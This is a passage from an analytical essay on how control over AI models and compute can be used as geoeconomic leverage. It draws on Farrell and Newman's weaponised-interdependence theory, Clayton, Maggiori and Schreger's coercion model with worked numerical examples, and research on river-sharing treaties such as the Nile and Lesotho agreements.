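Customers could also ask governments to make developers serve them, but current law offers little help. American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, so Windsurf would have had a weak case. The EU has an AI Act and an office to enforce it, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out in the spring of 2026 that EU regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access to their newest models. Even a regulator with full power to inspect a model could not give a bank or hospital the right to use it.

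A rule on access could require developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let an outside body hear appeals, without forcing them to sell dangerous models to everyone. The safety argument for restricting access would still hold, but developers would lose some of the private discretion that critics object to. The rule would also slow decisions, which matters if the head start for defenders lasts only six months.

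Government control could equally narrow access, as the June order did. A European bank that dislikes depending on Anthropic's judgement may still prefer that to depending on the US government's.

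## When control pushes others to build alternatives

Ethiopia built its own dam and China funds its own chip production, but Iraq and Syria, which also resented a hegemon, built nothing comparable. Two theories from outside water politics help explain such differences. One, from political science, describes how control of a network becomes a weapon. The other, from economics, explains how much the controlling party can demand before others do better by building a substitute.

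### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that globalisation concentrated power, although many writers had expected it to spread power by making every country depend on many others. The paper's explanation is that networks tend to grow around hubs. A bank choosing a payment system joins the one that most banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Even a rival with a better product then has to persuade many users to switch at about the same time.

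Companies create these hubs to cut costs or gain market power. A government with authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect), but only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, with the internet. The United States and its European allies could together obtain SWIFT's data and exclude a country's banks, as they did to Iran in 2012. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of data from American companies, but it had no legal means of making them shut out other states. The EU had SWIFT on its territory, but its powers over finance were so fragmented that it could act only when all its members agreed.

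By this test, the United States had more power over AI in June 2026 than it had over the internet in 2019, since one legally contested letter was enough to make Anthropic cut off foreign users.

Some markets have no hub to control. Farrell and Newman's example is oil, which has enough sellers that no government can easily deny it to a buyer. The market for ordinary AI models is probably closer to oil than to chip packaging, which may be why developers have had more trouble keeping customers than TSMC has.

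Farrell and Newman expect that a hegemon will eventually lose a hub it uses too often, because users stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They point to the American export ban on ZTE in 2018, which appears to have made China's government rethink its reliance on foreign chips. China had set up its chip fund four years earlier, so the ban can at most have sped up an existing policy. Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine. That October, President Vladimir Putin said that countries were already setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

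On this account, the greatest danger to the hegemon comes from its allies rather than its rivals, because allies already control some of the hubs or could credibly build their own. Farrell and Newman do not try to predict when users will leave. Predicting that requires a way to compare what a hegemon takes from users with what they would have to give up to leave.

### How much a hegemon can demand

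Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model one hegemon and many other countries. Each government first decides how far to subsidise a home alternative and restrict the use of the hegemon's product. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A firm can keep its access if it does something costly in return, such as making a payment or buying less from another supplier. If it refuses, it has to manage with whatever else it can get. The firm accepts if

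V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the firm earns with access, T is the cost of meeting the hegemon's demands, and V° is what the firm would earn from its fallback alone. A firm complies as long as its earnings with access, minus the cost of the demands, are at least what it would earn from the fallback. The largest cost the hegemon can impose is therefore V − V°, and this gap is its power over the firm. The hegemon can widen the gap by making access more valuable or by making the fallback worse. In the model it does both, for instance by pressing foreign firms to use less of their home alternative, which then stays small and inefficient.

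If the hegemon takes as much as it can, the firm is left with exactly V°. Its country then gains nothing from better access to the hegemon's service but gains the full value of any improvement in the firm's fallback. This is why governments pay for alternatives that are worse than the hegemon's product, and why doing so can make sense even if the alternatives are little used. In the simplest version of the model, every country stops using the hegemon's service entirely and the hegemon loses all its power. Clayton and colleagues regard that as an extreme case, and their more general version produces only a tendency to move away from what the hegemon controls.

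A firm has less reason than its government to build an alternative, because it considers only its own costs. This helps explain why Chinese technology companies were keener on Nvidia's chips than their government was. In a follow-up paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a hegemon builds power by exploiting the difference between what a demand costs the targeted firm and what compliance is worth to the hegemon. A firm may therefore give up something that matters little to it but a great deal to the hegemon.

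Governments acting separately can also build too many alternatives. When one country's banks leave a global payment system, the system becomes less useful to the banks that remain, which gives their governments more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their simple model, every country ends up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce anyone. The loop is probably weaker for AI models, since a model does not get worse for German users when French users give it up. But chip factories and frontier training runs have very large fixed costs, so a dozen national versions would still be an expensive way to gain security.

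### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that access to a hegemon's compute is worth 40 a year to a user, and that the user's fallback is worth 20 a year. The hegemon can then extract up to 20 a year. If the user spent 10 a year for three years on a better fallback, it would be worth 35 a year from the start and obsolete after the three years. During that time, the hegemon could extract at most 5 a year.

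| What happens | User's yearly net | Hegemon's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemon demands 20, user does not build | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 |
| User builds, hegemon can demand only 5 | 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 | 5 |
| Hegemon credibly caps its demand at 14, user does not build | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 |

If the hegemon demands 20, the user builds an alternative, because building leaves it with 25 instead of 20. It keeps using the hegemon's compute but pays much less for it. If the hegemon can credibly promise to take no more than 14, the user does slightly better by not building, and the hegemon earns 14 instead of 5. Any credible cap below 15 would keep the user from building.

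The cost of building matters as much as the demand. If the better fallback cost 20 a year, the user would net only 15 with it. The user would keep paying the hegemon the full 20, however resentfully, and the hegemon would have no reason to offer a cap. Ethiopia was roughly in this position until economic growth and Chinese lending made a large dam affordable.

How much the hegemon can demand also depends on how long the alternative lasts. If the same spending bought a fallback that lasted six years, it would cost an average of 5 a year, the user would net 30 by building it, and the hegemon would have to keep its demand below 10. If the fallback lasted as long as a dam, that limit would be barely above the 5 that the hegemon could get anyway. A hegemon can therefore charge more for access to things that go out of date quickly, such as AI models, than to things its users could replace once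 and keep for decades.

So far the user has been sure of its access. Now suppose the hegemon cuts it off with probability q each year. Under the cap of 14, a user that has not built an alternative nets 26 in a normal year and its fallback of 20 in a year when it is cut off, for an average of 26 − 6q. A user that has built one nets 35 − 10 = 25 whether or not it is cut off. The user therefore builds once q exceeds one in six.

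A lower price can make up for some unreliability. With a cap of 10, the user would accept up to a one in two chance of losing access. But these figures depend on the user being able to switch to its fallback immediately. If switching were so disruptive that a year without access was worth only 8, the user's average under the cap of 14 would be 26 − 18q, and it would build once the chance of losing access exceeded one in eighteen.

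This is a good reason to think the June 2026 cut-off encouraged alternatives more than might be expected of an 18-day interruption. It gave every foreign user a reason to raise its estimate of q, even though it did not make American models more expensive. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese government's wariness of Nvidia's H20 in 2025.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

A hegemon's power over a buyer depends on how much of the supply it can withhold and how easily the buyer can use something else. Suppose the hegemon controls a share ω of a country's imports of some input and withholds all of it. Clayton and colleagues calculate that the effective price of those imports is then multiplied by

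(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers swap one foreign supplier for another. They use a σ of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for all other goods and services. The formula then gives these increases:

| Share withheld | Financial services | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.15 times |
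| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 366 times | 2.5 times |

As the share approaches 100%, the price rises without limit. Domestic suppliers reduce the harm, so a large economy with its own banks would suffer much less than the table suggests.

Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon whose share of finance fell from 90% to 80% would suffer an "enormous loss of power". "Enormous" seems a little strong. Their full formula allows for home suppliers and measures power as a percentage loss of profit. With their numbers for finance, the fall from 90% to 80% removes about a third of the hegemon's power from finance, while a fall from 99% to 90% removes half or more. So a small alternative is worth most to a buyer when the hegemon controls nearly all of the supply.

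Using trade data for 2019, they find that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing. They also find that a coalition of the United States and its allies often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import. The coalition includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so it also contains most of the tightest chokepoints in chipmaking. The United States alone could not have kept advanced chip-making tools from China. If even one of these allies began to sell freely, the coalition would lose far more power than that country's share of world trade would suggest. This supports Farrell and Newman's view that allies are the greater danger.

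The hegemon loses more power than the new supplier gains. A country that buys 10% of its financial services from China and the rest from the American coalition can resist much of the coalition's pressure without becoming very dependent on China. Clayton and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the business rule "China plus one", under which Western managers keep at least one supplier outside China.

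Applying these numbers directly to compute would be unwise. The model treats each buyer as too small to affect prices, so a supplier with a tenth of the market can always serve one more customer. In a memory shortage, if one maker cut off a buyer, the others would have little left to sell, whatever their market shares. The steepness argument also makes diversification look easier than it is at the top of the supply chain. A second maker of EUV machines with a tenth of the market would greatly weaken ASML's hold, but no company has managed to become one.

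### Promising to take less

The cap of 14 in the illustration represents a commitment by the hegemon, made in advance, to take only a modest fixed share of what its users earn with access. In the model, other countries then restrict its product much less, and both the hegemon and its users do better than when everyone builds a separate system. Clayton and colleagues think this is one reason a dominant country might set up bodies such as the World Trade Organization and accept rules that bind mainly itself. The hegemon's strength, which hegemonic stability theory treats as the source of lasting order, depends in this model partly on its restraint.

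Once users have decided not to build, the hegemon could raise its demand from 14 to 20, and they would have no better fallback. Users who expect this will build anyway. The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise and includes little about how to make that promise believable.

The royalty formula in the treaty between South Africa and Lesotho splits what South Africa saves compared with its best alternative, which is very close to the model's V − V°. The treaty has lasted since 1986, probably in part because the formula lets each government check whether the other is keeping its promise.

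Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, tested more generally whether the design of a river treaty affects the risk of military conflict between its signatories. They checked treaties for joint monitoring, procedures for settling disputes, enforcement, and the delegation of authority to an international organisation, and compared the results with data on water availability and conflict from 1950 to 2000. Scarce water made conflict more likely, but treaties with more of these four features offset the risk.

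This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants a hegemon to bind itself, though states that already get on well may be more willing to sign a demanding treaty. The study also measures military conflict, which is very different from quietly funding a substitute. American allies who hope for guaranteed access to frontier models do not yet have any of the four treaty features in place.

### Unequal power and river treaties

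Statistical studies disagree about whether unequal power makes states more likely to sign river treaties. Tir and Ackerman (2009), in *Politics of Formalized River Cooperation*, studied neighbouring states worldwide that shared a river between 1948 and 2000. They found that a treaty was more likely when one state was much stronger than the other. Trade ties, democracy and water scarcity also made a treaty more likely. They concluded that earlier writers had exaggerated the importance of who was upstream and of recent military conflict.

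*Why have some countries on international rivers been successful negotiating treaties?* (2004) offers contrary evidence. It groups international rivers by how unequal the states along them are in economic and political power, and also considers each state's position on the river. Rivers whose states had "countervailing" power, meaning that each side's strength was offset by another's, were far more likely to have treaties than other types.

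Both findings could be right, because one study compares neighbouring states and the other compares rivers. On a river shared by several states, a strong state may sign a treaty with one weak neighbour and leave the others out. Egypt's 1959 agreement with Sudan would count as a treaty between unequal neighbours, even though it gave Ethiopia nothing and helped set up the later conflict. A sample of neighbouring states also excludes the most important dispute on the Nile, because Egypt and Ethiopia share no border.

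A treaty is also poor evidence that the weaker side is content. *The Geographical Dimensions of Hydro politics* notes that Tir and Ackerman themselves, citing earlier work, accept that a much stronger state can force a weaker one to sign away most of the benefits. Unequal power might therefore produce more treaties because one side can dictate them. Lesotho signed in 1986, months after a blockade and a coup, and freely agreed to the second phase in 2011, but a count of treaties does not distinguish between the two.

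The role of geography is also unsettled. *River Conflicts and Hydrological Dominance* (Boyes and Lynch-Dombroski, 2025) argues that a state's relative control over the water can be crucial to whether it cooperates or fights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that others had exaggerated the importance of geographic position.

Data on disputes have a similar gap. *The ICOW River Claims DataSet* records a claim only when official representatives of a government explicitly contest how another state uses a river. Lebanon's complaints about the Jordan easily qualify, but a government that surveys a dam site and saves money without complaining does not appear in the data. The model of Clayton and colleagues at least gives a reason to look for those preparations, since a better fallback reduces a hegemon's power.

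But the model leaves out legitimacy. Its firms comply because refusing would leave them worse off, which covers only the coercive and utilitarian mechanisms on Ian Lustick's list. It cannot explain why a party might accept a bad bargain it considers normal, or reject a good one it considers humiliating, as Ethiopia arguably did when it refused Egypt's money. The model also assumes that the hegemon never has to carry out its threat, because its demands are always just low enough for firms to accept. Under the order against Anthropic's models, however, foreign users lost access before anyone had asked them for anything.
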